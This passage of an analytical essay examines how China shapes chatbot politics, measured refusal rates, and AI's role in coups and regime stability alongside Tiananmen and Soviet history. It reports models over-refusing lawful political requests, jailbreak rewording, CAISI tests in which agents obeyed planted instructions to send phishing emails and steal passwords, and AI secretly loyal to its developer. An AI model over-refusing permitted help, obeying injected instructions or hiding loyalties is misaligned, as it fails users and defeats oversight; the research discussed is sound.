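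The questions a model should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore has to train its chatbot to give answers that the regulator will accept, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics won't pass.

Companies may have to do more than the standard requires. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite 2024 reporting that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party.

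The standard is formally a recommendation, and its English translators say it is unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete so fiercely. The political rules have more force. The regulator can fine a company or shut it down, and Pan and Xu describe a campaign between April and July 2025 that required companies to improve their filters for politically sensitive content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified again this year because of rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

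### How the line gets into a model

Developers can shape a model's politics by choosing its training data, fine-tuning its behaviour, and filtering its inputs and outputs. According to Ball and Hackemann, changing the training data takes the most resources and has the deepest effect, while filtering takes few resources and has only a superficial effect.

Chinese companies remove banned material before training, and the standard bars any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content. The state also supplies text, such as a "mainstream values corpus" from the Party newspaper, the *People's Daily*. A model can't easily reproduce facts missing from its training data, but developers need enormous amounts of text, and the standard lets them use foreign data if they mix it sensibly with domestic data.

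Text from Chinese state media has also entered American models, without Beijing having to pressure the companies that make them. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that such text can make a model more favourable to the leaders and institutions it praises.

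In fine-tuning, developers reward some answers and penalise others, or train the model on a written set of principles. The question banks are useful for this too, because the standard suggests that companies use them "to optimize the model" as well as to test it.

Filters are the easiest control to update. Journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. Pan and Xu saw Baidu's Ernie Bot end a conversation and erase it from the user's history. But such a filter is part of the company's service, so it no longer applies when someone downloads the model and runs it privately, and any slant that remains is in the model itself.

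### What the models refuse to say

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. Most of the models were from 2023, with DeepSeek and GPT-4o added in 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. But the rate for two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, was about 8%, within the American range.

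The language of the question made much less difference than where the developer was based. It should have mattered a great deal if the Chinese models had just learned from censored text. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least. These findings suggest that the rules are a cause, though ChatGLM also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that their comparison can't prove what caused the difference.

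Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some were about organising other people and some only about expressing an opinion, and each request either supported or opposed the government. Each had versions set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, with almost nothing else changed.

| Share of requests refused, in English | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
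|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Moonshot's Kimi, for instance, offered a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and recommended official channels instead. American models were also more cautious with requests about China, so Beijing's rules can't explain all of this caution.

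The greater resistance to organising resembles older Chinese censorship, which often tolerated criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring a crowd together. Even when the cause was pro-government, the Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people.

The models were also less selective than the older censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. They did this even though they could tell the difference. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four models never refused, and those three recognised plain criticism 95% of the time. Developers may be overcautious because a forbidden answer could hurt them more than an unhelpful one, but the refusals could also be a side effect of other safety training.

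Liu and colleagues argue that refusing so much criticism deprives the regime of information, as other censorship does. This seems only partly right, because the company still has the user's question and the standard requires it to monitor what users type. The regime would lose information only if people learned to stop asking.

When requests were in Chinese rather than English, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. But in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% of their English ones, the models gave heavily qualified help or pointed to official channels without openly refusing. A test that counts only refusals will therefore miss some of the control that Chinese users experience.

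ASPI tested Chinese models with 200 politically sensitive images and found that the models censored images as well as text.

### Are newer models stricter?

In *Red Lines*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) says that Chinese models move closer to the Party line with each new version. The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from CAISI, which asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measured how many Party talking points their answers reflected. CAISI ran the models without the companies' apps, so the scores reflect the models rather than any added filters.

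DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 9.3% in Chinese, and an update four months later scored 25.7%. In English, the score rose from 0.9% to 15.9%. American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%.

DeepSeek clearly became stricter in early 2025, but in the next round of tests, later models from other companies did not go further. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that this model, released in November 2025, reflected about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's May update. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B scored only about 14%, according to Remler. Scores from different rounds aren't comparable because CAISI added questions after the first, but it tested these three models together.

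### What the constraint costs

CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a topic that the Party probably considers sensitive. Remler reports an increase of up to 50%. This is a relative figure, so if 20% of programs normally had such flaws, as many as 30% would have them with the worst topic.

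Training the model to avoid certain subjects may have made its work worse whenever they came up, though probably no one intended this. If it did, China's security agencies could suffer more than most users, because their work constantly involves these subjects.

The constraint can also make a model less useful for harmless tasks. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao.

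There is little sign that political training has made these models less capable more broadly. DeepSeek's stricter update did better than the original R1 on seven of the eight benchmarks that NIST reports, and scored less than a point lower on the eighth. Kimi K2 Thinking, which is about as censored in Chinese, scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. These models might have improved more without political training, but it hasn't kept them far from the frontier.

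The filing system also hasn't stopped companies from releasing products. In 2024, 238 services completed the process. The total was 611 in November 2025, according to the think tank CEIAS, and another 185 services had completed it by the end of February. These numbers don't show how long each company waited, and even a few weeks would matter when the gap between the two powers is only months. Still, they give little support to the hope that an autocracy must choose between controlling AI and keeping up with a freer rival.

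### Can an ideology be trained in so that it lasts?

A political line in a model would last only if it survived further training, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some Chinese models still followed Beijing's line after Japanese companies had retrained them. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* also found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove Beijing's line.

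*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a case in which the Party line did not carry over from a Chinese model to one trained on its outputs. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained the new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. The DeepSeek model wrote that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model wrote that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

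These results may be compatible. The Japanese companies started with the Chinese models themselves, including whatever political training they contained. CTGT's model was designed for financial work and learned from DeepSeek's answers, so it may be that few of those answers were about politics. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over.

Users can also get around the Party line without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues used a program to reword requests that Chinese models had refused in English, and the models eventually complied in 74.5% of cases. They describe these results as preliminary, but CAISI found a similar weakness for harmful requests in general. When CAISI used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

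Research on American models suggests why the training might be so shallow. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misconduct in a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Training it on cases that closely resembled the test also reduced misconduct in the test, but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits.

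Chinese regulation encourages something close to the less successful method, because companies can train their models on the kinds of questions inspectors will ask. A model trained this way could pass the inspection but follow the Party line only weakly elsewhere. That would fit Kimi K2 Thinking's results (26% in Chinese, 7% in English and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic) and Lopez's finding that Chinese models still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian.

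The Party could instead try to teach a model why the Party should rule, but even that might not work reliably. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The Party's line changes, as it did on zero covid, and a model that had deeply absorbed the old policy might resist the new one. A ruler would therefore want a model that follows whoever currently speaks for the Party, but people may disagree about who that is during a succession struggle.

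### Could AI turn against the regime?

Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that no autocracy can count on autonomous AI to obey. States control people through threats and appeals to loyalty and sacrifice. An AI agent doesn't fear prison, can move or multiply very quickly, and can only imitate devotion to the nation. Veitch concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

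This doesn't follow from the lack of feeling alone. An AI system could behave loyally without feeling any loyalty, and it need not share a human adviser's hope of doing well under the next ruler. But Veitch is right that a regime would lose its familiar means of control. It would have to rely on training that may fail in situations its developers didn't foresee.

Democracies have the same problem, but an autocracy may be slower to notice it. China's standard calls for companies to check their models for hidden backdoors, but its 31 listed risks concern training data and generated content, not an AI agent that works against its operators. An engineer who found signs of disloyalty in a model the leadership trusted might also hesitate to report them.

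A more immediate danger is that someone else could take control of an agent. CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material AI agents handled during simulated tasks. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow the instructions, and some sent phishing emails or stole passwords. An AI agent used by the police could, with this weakness, end up serving a foreign intelligence service or a rival faction in the Party.

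### Alignment research and the censors

Better alignment methods would help a regime make its models follow orders and keep to the Party line. Ball and Hackemann therefore warn that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend, and the methods work regardless of who those people are. Developers can train a model not to describe a massacre in the same way they train it not to explain how to build a bomb.

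In Liu and colleagues' tests, only Claude and Gemini both refused many political requests and kept refusing when the requests were reworded. If Chinese developers learned how to make their own models as resistant to rewording, far fewer users would get around the censorship. Safety research in a democratic power could then help to entrench authoritarian rule in its rival.

Ball and Hackemann oppose ending alignment research. Some people might favor ending it on the grounds that tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards protect freedom, much as virtual private networks do for people behind a national firewall. But Ball and Hackemann point to reported suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots and to the help that unrestricted models could give terrorists, and they expect the danger to grow as AI becomes more autonomous.

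Alignment methods can help make a domestic model follow the Party line, which a ban on foreign models, such as China's blocking of ChatGPT from February 2023, can't do. Critics might say the warning is exaggerated because governments can censor AI in simpler ways, but those bans don't control what domestic models say. Critics can also point to courts and constitutional rights, which limit this kind of misuse in democracies but offer little protection in China.

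Ball and Hackemann recommend testing models independently for censorship, encouraging competition among them and teaching users to be more critical. These measures would mostly help people who can choose between models. Someone in China who learns that every approved chatbot follows the same line still has few alternatives.

### What officials and citizens might come to believe

These experiments measure what models write, which is only indirect evidence of what people believe. Language models could affect officials' daily work, since police and prosecutors already use them to assess risks and review evidence. A model that has learned to avoid sensitive subjects might leave them out of a summary or make them sound less serious, and the official reading the summary would then know less than the people who wrote the original reports.

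Liu and colleagues' classification test gives some idea of how often this might happen. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi sorted all the political material without refusing. ByteDance's Doubao refused 62 of 432 times, always when the material was about organising people in China. An official who relied on Doubao would therefore get the least help with such organising, which is the subject that worries the Party most. The government could avoid this by choosing a different model or commissioning a less restricted one, but it would then have to decide which officials to trust with it.

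Far more citizens than officials use these models. Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot alone passed 50 million daily users during the Spring Festival in 2026, according to Remler. Pan and Xu expect censorship to have the greatest effect on people who know little about politics. Well-informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test the model, while others want to know the answer. Users can tell when a website is blocked, but they may not realise that a vague or false answer is censorship.

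The censorship also doesn't have to be hard to evade to be effective. Liu and colleagues draw on research by the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who showed that small obstacles that determined users can get past still keep many people in China from finding information. Most people won't reword a question to a model dozens of times to get an answer.

Chatbots will probably have less influence on people's beliefs about things they can see for themselves. A worker who hasn't been paid won't believe a chatbot's claim that wages are arriving on time. But people too young to remember the 1989 crackdown in Beijing depend on other people's accounts of it, and many of them may now ask a chatbot first.

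## Beijing 1989: regimes that no longer need soldiers and workers to obey

The Communist Party survived the protests of 1989 because soldiers obeyed its order to clear Beijing by force. They killed hundreds of people, or by some estimates thousands, on 3 and 4 June. Major General Xu Qinxian, who led the elite 38th Group Army, had refused to take part, and a military court tried him in secret in 1990. A six-hour video of the trial appeared online in November 2025. Historians interviewed for The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) saw no reason to doubt that it was authentic.

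### A general who said no

Xu was in hospital with a kidney stone on 18 May when his superiors summoned him. They told him to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles to Beijing within two days. A court transcript, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), records his account of his reply. He said that the protests needed a political solution, and that if the government had to use force, the police should be enough. He argued that battle lines were clear in a war, but here good and bad people were mixed together. He also suggested that the country's top political bodies discuss the order first.

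Prosecutors accused Xu of saying that such an order should come from the state and not the Party, but he denied saying this. The accusation was serious because the Chinese army belongs to the Party. In *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, Torigian (2026) judges that Xu probably did mention the national legislature but did not dispute the Party's command of the army.

Xu's refusal was also less complete than in the legend. He telephoned the order to his army's political commissar but said he would not take part himself. He told the court he had thought the unit should obey. According to Torigian, fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead the troops, and he started giving instructions. But Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had already decided to replace him. The court sentenced Xu to five years in prison, according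 to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025).

The 38th went in without Xu. Residents blocked it on 20 May, but in June, under a new commander, it became notorious for shooting bystanders as well as people who resisted. Other senior figures shared Xu's doubts. Seven retired generals and two retired marshals asked for a peaceful solution, and the Party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, refused to enforce martial law.

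None of them organised resistance. Torigian explains that rejecting Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, would have meant rejecting the Party that gave their lives meaning, and that open defiance could have brought punishment on others too. The way the leadership gave the order may also have discouraged resistance. The historian Wu Renhua told The New York Times that Xu, and perhaps other generals, received it individually, which would have kept them from sharing their concerns.

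In Romania seven months later, refusal spread through the whole army. Soldiers at first obeyed orders to fire on crowds in Timișoara and Bucharest. The regime also sent trainloads of factory workers to help put down the revolt in Timișoara, but the workers joined it. On the morning of 22 December, the defence minister, Vasile Milea, died of a gunshot wound. Investigators later concluded that he had shot himself, but many soldiers believed that the regime had murdered him, and they went over to the protesters en masse. His successor, Victor Stănculescu, later said he had faced possible execution by both Nicolae Ceaușescu and the revolutionaries. He sent the troops back to their barracks without telling Ceaușescu, then persuaded him to flee by helicopter.

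The Chinese leadership could replace Xu because nearly everyone else was still obeying. Ceaușescu lost his soldiers and his defence minister on the same day. A regime can usually survive one refusal, so its fate depends mostly on whether the others expect the refusal to spread.

### The problem of armed protectors

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can be disloyal either by staging a coup or by standing aside while a revolt succeeds. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to save the ruler. Paine finds that such an army will be loyal only if the revolt is radical enough to threaten the regime's entire elite.

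Rulers have tried to solve this by creating rival forces that answer directly to them. Barany (2013), in *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, gives several examples, including Romania's secret police, the Securitate. Elite units like these are usually more loyal than the regular army, but not always. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia built up an Imperial Guard loyal to him personally, and in December 1960 the Guard tried to overthrow him.

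Barany also argues that conscripts are much less willing than volunteers to use violence against demonstrators, because they come from the same population. He lists seven revolts since 2000 that succeeded in countries with conscript armies, including those in Serbia, Tunisia and Egypt, and four that failed against professional soldiers. The pattern is suggestive but not very strong, since one of the four failures was in Iran, which has conscription, and many of the Chinese soldiers who fired in 1989 were also conscripts. If ties to the crowd do make soldiers hesitate, replacing them with machines would remove that restraint.

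### Replacing the people who might refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove a ruler's dependence on other people. Anyone who seizes power, or holds it by force, has so far needed soldiers to control the streets, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that could do all these jobs would let a few people take or keep power without the many thousands they used to need. Whoever controlled the systems' training or instructions could make them loyal to one person instead of to the law or an institution.

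An AI system's loyalty might be open, as when a head of state orders military robots that obey only him. It might also be secret if a developer trained a system to seem neutral but serve the developer when needed. Davidson and his colleagues also worry that a small group could gain an advantage simply by having much better AI than anyone else.

They are mainly concerned with how someone might seize power, including in a democracy, but the argument applies equally to a ruler already in power. In a democracy, legislators, courts and outside auditors could at least demand that military AI obey the law, and could check it for hidden loyalties. An autocrat could openly order that the AI be loyal to him, and nobody would have the authority to stop him.

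The argument depends on very capable machines. Armed drones might disperse a crowd, but a regime also has to search homes, guard prisoners and hold a city for months, and Chinese police robots do not yet make arrests. The machines would also need repairs, ammunition and electricity. As long as people supply these, some of the power to refuse passes from soldiers to technicians. This check on the regime disappears only when machines can do the supporting work too.

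The AI would also have to stay loyal in a mass uprising, which its developers could never fully rehearse. The patchy results of political training in Chinese chatbots suggest that this loyalty would be hard to guarantee. Copies of the same system would tend to fail together. Suppose a ruler sends 20 units to clear a city, and each human commander has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least half refuse is about 1 in 140,000. If 20 copies of one AI system command the units instead, and the system has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is 1 in 100. Human refusals aren't really independent, and Romanian soldiers, for example, influenced one another. But a ruler may have time to replace the first general who hesitates, while a flaw or a hidden instruction could affect every copy of an AI at once. He could reduce this risk by using several different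 systems, but he would then have to trust several groups of developers.

Even AI that met all these conditions might have made little difference in Beijing, where the Party suppressed the protests without Xu, but it would have mattered far more in Bucharest.

### Purges, and who keeps the final decision

No army is close to running without people. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has dealt with commanders he distrusts by removing them. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports that five of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone by August. The remaining member had spent his career investigating officers, not commanding troops. By one estimate, only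 about a fifth of the military's key posts were permanently filled.

Xi has told officers that the Party survived 1989 because the army stayed loyal and "not a single soldier was swayed by the enemy". Xu's trial undermines that account, and the trial may help explain why Xi considers hesitation so dangerous. Torigian asks whether today's army would be as quick to kill for Xi, who lacks Deng's prestige as a revolutionary leader.

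Lim connects the purges with the military's growing use of AI. He thinks Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes that machines can make up for the experience he has removed. The military's newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, gives this idea almost no support. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles for certain phrases and found that the number of articles giving human commanders the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled, which makes the increase less striking. Throughout, the newspaper has argued that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

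Lim takes this as evidence that replacing commanders would go against the military's stated position. But Xi chairs the commission that owns the newspaper, so he presumably accepts the message. It may even suit him, because he can dismiss or imprison a commander who fails, but not software.

The Chinese military also wants AI mainly for fighting other armies. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from Chinese military journals and newspapers. It finds plans to strike targets sooner after finding them and to improve logistics. A system that helps to sink an American ship would be of little use for clearing protesters from a square, and if a system only advises commanders, the regime still needs soldiers to carry out their orders.

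The purges could also make that advice worse. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, just as local officials have reason to hide protests. Lim notes that targeting systems, which mostly use sensors, are less vulnerable. The most vulnerable systems are those meant to compensate for commanders the leadership doesn't trust.

### Why insiders may resist

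Civilian officials have already switched off AI that monitored them. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported on "Zero Trust", an anti-corruption system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with Party discipline bodies. It compared data from more than 150 government databases, looking for signs such as an unexplained property purchase or a contract that went to an official's relative. Since 2012 it had flagged 8,721 officials, although it covered only about 1% of the country. Several local governments in Hunan province stopped using it, and one of the researchers suggested officials there weren't comfortable with it.

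The obvious reason for officials to resist Zero Trust was to protect themselves, but the system also had faults. It could flag an official without explaining why, so investigators still had to find the evidence themselves. Local governments might also have worried about giving one program so much sensitive data. Zero Trust is therefore only modest evidence of resistance by insiders, and it is little help in predicting what would happen if Beijing insisted on such a system everywhere.

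Officials and officers stand to lose more than bribes if the state is fully automated. A ruler puts up with powerful subordinates partly because he needs them, and they lose that protection once he can replace them with software. Their best chance to resist is before the new system works, while the ruler still depends on them to introduce it. An attempt to make coups impossible could therefore provoke one. But the officials and officers would have to act together, and each might welcome a system that watched his rivals.

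If the ruler succeeded, the people who controlled the AI would be his new armed protectors. Shih, Zhang and Liu's *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes* offers a mathematical model that is useful for thinking about them. In it, a dictator faces a series of threats that he can't handle alone, so he appoints a skilled lieutenant. Each time the lieutenant resolves a crisis, he gains allies and knowledge of how the regime works. Eventually he may be strong enough to take over, and the dictator must either purge him and face the next crisis without him, or keep him and risk a coup. An official who ran the AI system that resolved every crisis would gain power in the same way.

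The model also allows a stable outcome, in which neither man moves against the other because each still needs the other's skills. AI could upset that balance if it made the dictator's skills unnecessary but left the lieutenant in charge of the machines.

A foreign rival would strengthen the lieutenant by making crises more frequent. But *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) finds that strong external threats make armies more loyal, because anyone who overthrows the government must then face the enemy. The same reasoning might restrain whoever controlled either power's military AI.

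A ruler could divide control so that no order took effect without the approval of several officials. This would protect him from any one of them, but together they could still refuse. Some of the old check on his power would survive, but perhaps five people would hold it instead of an army.

### When the state no longer needs workers

Citizens can also limit a ruler by refusing to work or pay taxes. A government that depends on their output has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and a general strike can seriously damage it. If AI produced most of the country's income, the government would lose much of this incentive. Competition with another power would no longer restore it, because the regime could keep up by building data centres and robots instead of investing in its people.

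Oil states are the usual comparison. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian. He attributed this partly to governments using oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces. A government could use income from AI in the same ways.

Later research cast doubt on whether oil causes autocracy. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no sign that growing dependence on resources made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Oil-rich autocracies may have been likely to be autocracies even without oil.

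Iran's shah had enormous oil revenues, but in 1978 his oil workers went on strike and cut off much of the money. A fully automated economy would have no such workers, so it could free a ruler from his citizens more completely than oil ever has. But a ruler can seize an oil field fairly easily, while AI income would probably come from many companies that need advanced chips, electricity and customers. He might have to bargain with those companies' owners, or with a foreign chip supplier, instead of with the public.

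The Chinese government still worries about what people without jobs might do. Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) describes a worker named Liu, whose Beijing employer replaced him with an automated system. In 2025 a court ruled that this was not a valid reason to dismiss him, and that a company must first try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find him another position. Beijing's labour bureau then published the decision as a model for similar disputes. The government meanwhile wants AI adoption across key sectors to reach 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

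Lawfare attributes the protection of workers to the Party's commitment to stable employment and its fear of collective action. One ruling can't prove those motives, since courts in many countries protect employees from sudden dismissal. But the explanation is plausible because workers in China lead more recorded protests than any other group. By protecting them, the Party has accepted a possible setback to a policy it cares about.

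The trouble that millions of people like Liu could cause probably protects him more than the value of his work does. They could keep that leverage after losing their jobs, but only while the regime needs human soldiers and police to control them. The order in which AI replaces people therefore matters. If AI replaces office and factory workers first, the Party could face mass unemployment while still relying on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. If machines take over policing first, the unemployed would have much less leverage.

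## The Soviet collapse and the case that a freer rival prevents permanent rule

Replacing soldiers and workers with machines would not stop a regime's leaders from losing faith in it. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this loss of faith was the main reason totalitarian rule ended in the Soviet Union and China, and that those leaders lost faith largely because freer countries existed alongside their own.

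### Caplan's case for having rivals

Caplan makes the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He concludes that these regimes could have carried on, but changed because new leaders came to power who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

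In his account, those leaders had doubts because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier. The regimes limited contact with foreigners, but news got in, and senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world for themselves. Losing faith in a regime after seeing people live better under a rival system is called the demonstration effect.

A regime could shield its future leaders from foreign influence by isolating itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it could then no longer borrow ideas from abroad, and might eventually fall so far behind that foreign powers could remove it at little risk to themselves. Japan faced a version of this problem. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes how it almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

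Caplan therefore most fears a world without free countries. A totalitarian world government could stagnate safely, because its officials would have nothing better to compare it with and nobody could overtake it. He estimates a 5% chance that such a government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if the number falls to one.

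The 0.1% figure is low almost by definition, because a world government can hardly emerge unless the number of countries falls. It doesn't measure how much a free rival shortens the life of an autocracy that rules only one country.

Caplan writes in a footnote that ordinary authoritarian regimes face only a weak form of the problem, because many of them provide reasonable prosperity and their citizens find the outside world only mildly demoralising. He also thinks China stopped being totalitarian under Deng Xiaoping. His theory therefore implies that the United States puts much less pressure on today's China than it put on the Soviet Union.

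A freer rival can also harm a closed regime without changing its leaders' minds. It can outgrow the regime and force it into an arms race, broadcast news to its people, invade, or take in those who leave. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* warns that people could not "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled everywhere.

### What brought down the Soviet Union

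Soviet economic growth slowed steadily after 1960 and dropped sharply in the mid-1970s. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that having a single rival made this decline much harder to bear. When Britain declined before the First World War, it could hope that the countries gaining on it would compete with one another. Soviet leaders compared their country with the United States, which gained whatever relative power the Soviet Union lost.

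They were also competing from a weak position. The CIA estimated that the Soviet economy peaked at 57% of the size of the American one in 1970, and many economists consider even that estimate too generous. In the early 1980s, defence took 15–20% of Soviet GDP, at least four times the American share. In 1987 the Soviet Union produced 51,000 personal computers, while the United States produced nearly 8.7 million. In October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that the country would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities.

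This helps explain why Communist rule was secure when life was at its worst. The economy grew rapidly under Stalin, so his officials could believe they were catching up with the West. By the 1980s, even officials who had never travelled abroad found that much harder to believe.

But Brooks and Wohlforth are explaining why Moscow retreated abroad, not why the Party lost power at home. Aron, in *Everything You Think You Know About the Collapse of the Soviet Union*, points out that the country had much the same resources in 1985 as ten years earlier, and had survived far greater calamities without loosening its grip. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff, agreed that America had pulled ahead in technology, but he disagreed with Gorbachev about what to do and joined the coup against him in August 1991.

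The historian Vladislav Zubok blames the collapse mostly on Gorbachev's choices. Democracy Digest's *Why the Soviet Union collapsed* reports his argument that Gorbachev moved power from the Party to elected councils, which separatists then used for their cause, while his financial reforms let the government print money without control. The Hub's *Review of Collapse* reports that Zubok also rejects the idea that Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme forced the Soviets to surrender. Gorbachev's dislike of force mattered too. In January 1991, 14 civilians died in a clash with Soviet forces in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, and Gorbachev disclaimed responsibility after seeming to encourage the use of force, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *A ship without a captain*.

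Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms after the Soviet Union fell, explains its collapse through oil and grain in *The Soviet Collapse* (Gaidar, 2007). The country paid for imported grain mainly by exporting oil and gas. In September 1985, Saudi Arabia stopped supporting the oil price, which cost Moscow about $20 billion a year. The government borrowed to cover the loss until 1989, when it sought a large loan from 300 banks and only five agreed to take part. It then had to ask Western governments, which could set political conditions. After the violence in the Baltic states in 1991, they told Moscow, in Gaidar's paraphrase, that it could do as it wished but should forget about $100 billion in credit.

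A rival that lends money can therefore make repression expensive. But the Soviet Union was exposed to this pressure mainly because of its own failures in farming and industry. A shortage of money also rarely breaks up a country. Beissinger (2023), in *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*, cites a study of 69 countries in which debt crises and runaway inflation were common but led to serious political instability in fewer than 7% of cases.

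Beissinger gives more weight to nationalism. Gorbachev's policy of openness, *glasnost*, let people discuss grievances that the Party had long suppressed, and nationalist movements grew quickly. In 1990 the Russian legislature voted 907 to 13 to declare Russia's sovereignty, which had been unimaginable three years earlier. Stopping these movements would have taken mass violence, which most of the Soviet elite were unwilling to use. The revolutions in Eastern Europe also encouraged Ukrainians to seek independence. This fits Bunce and Koesel's view in *International Threats and Authoritarian Resilience* that waves of political change abroad threaten autocrats far more than foreign programmes to promote democracy do.

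The most famous example of the demonstration effect came late, in September 1989, when Boris Yeltsin, later Russia's first president, made an unplanned stop at a supermarket near Houston. He wrote in a memoir that the full shelves made him "sick with despair for the Soviet people". *How Randall's grocery store ended the Cold War* (2013) quotes the memoir, along with the Russian political scientist Lilia Shevtsova, who says the visit made him a reformer. But he already had a reputation as one, as The Federalist's *How a Russian's Grocery Store Trip in 1989 Exposed the Lie* (2019) acknowledges, and revolts had broken out across the Soviet Union before his trip.

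Aleksandr Yakovlev, the adviser most responsible for *glasnost*, is a better test. He had studied in New York and spent a decade as ambassador to Canada, yet he wrote fiercely anti-American books, and what he criticized most about Soviet life was its constant lying. *The "Mystery" of the Soviet Collapse*, also by Aron, treats his ideas as a cause of the collapse in their own right.

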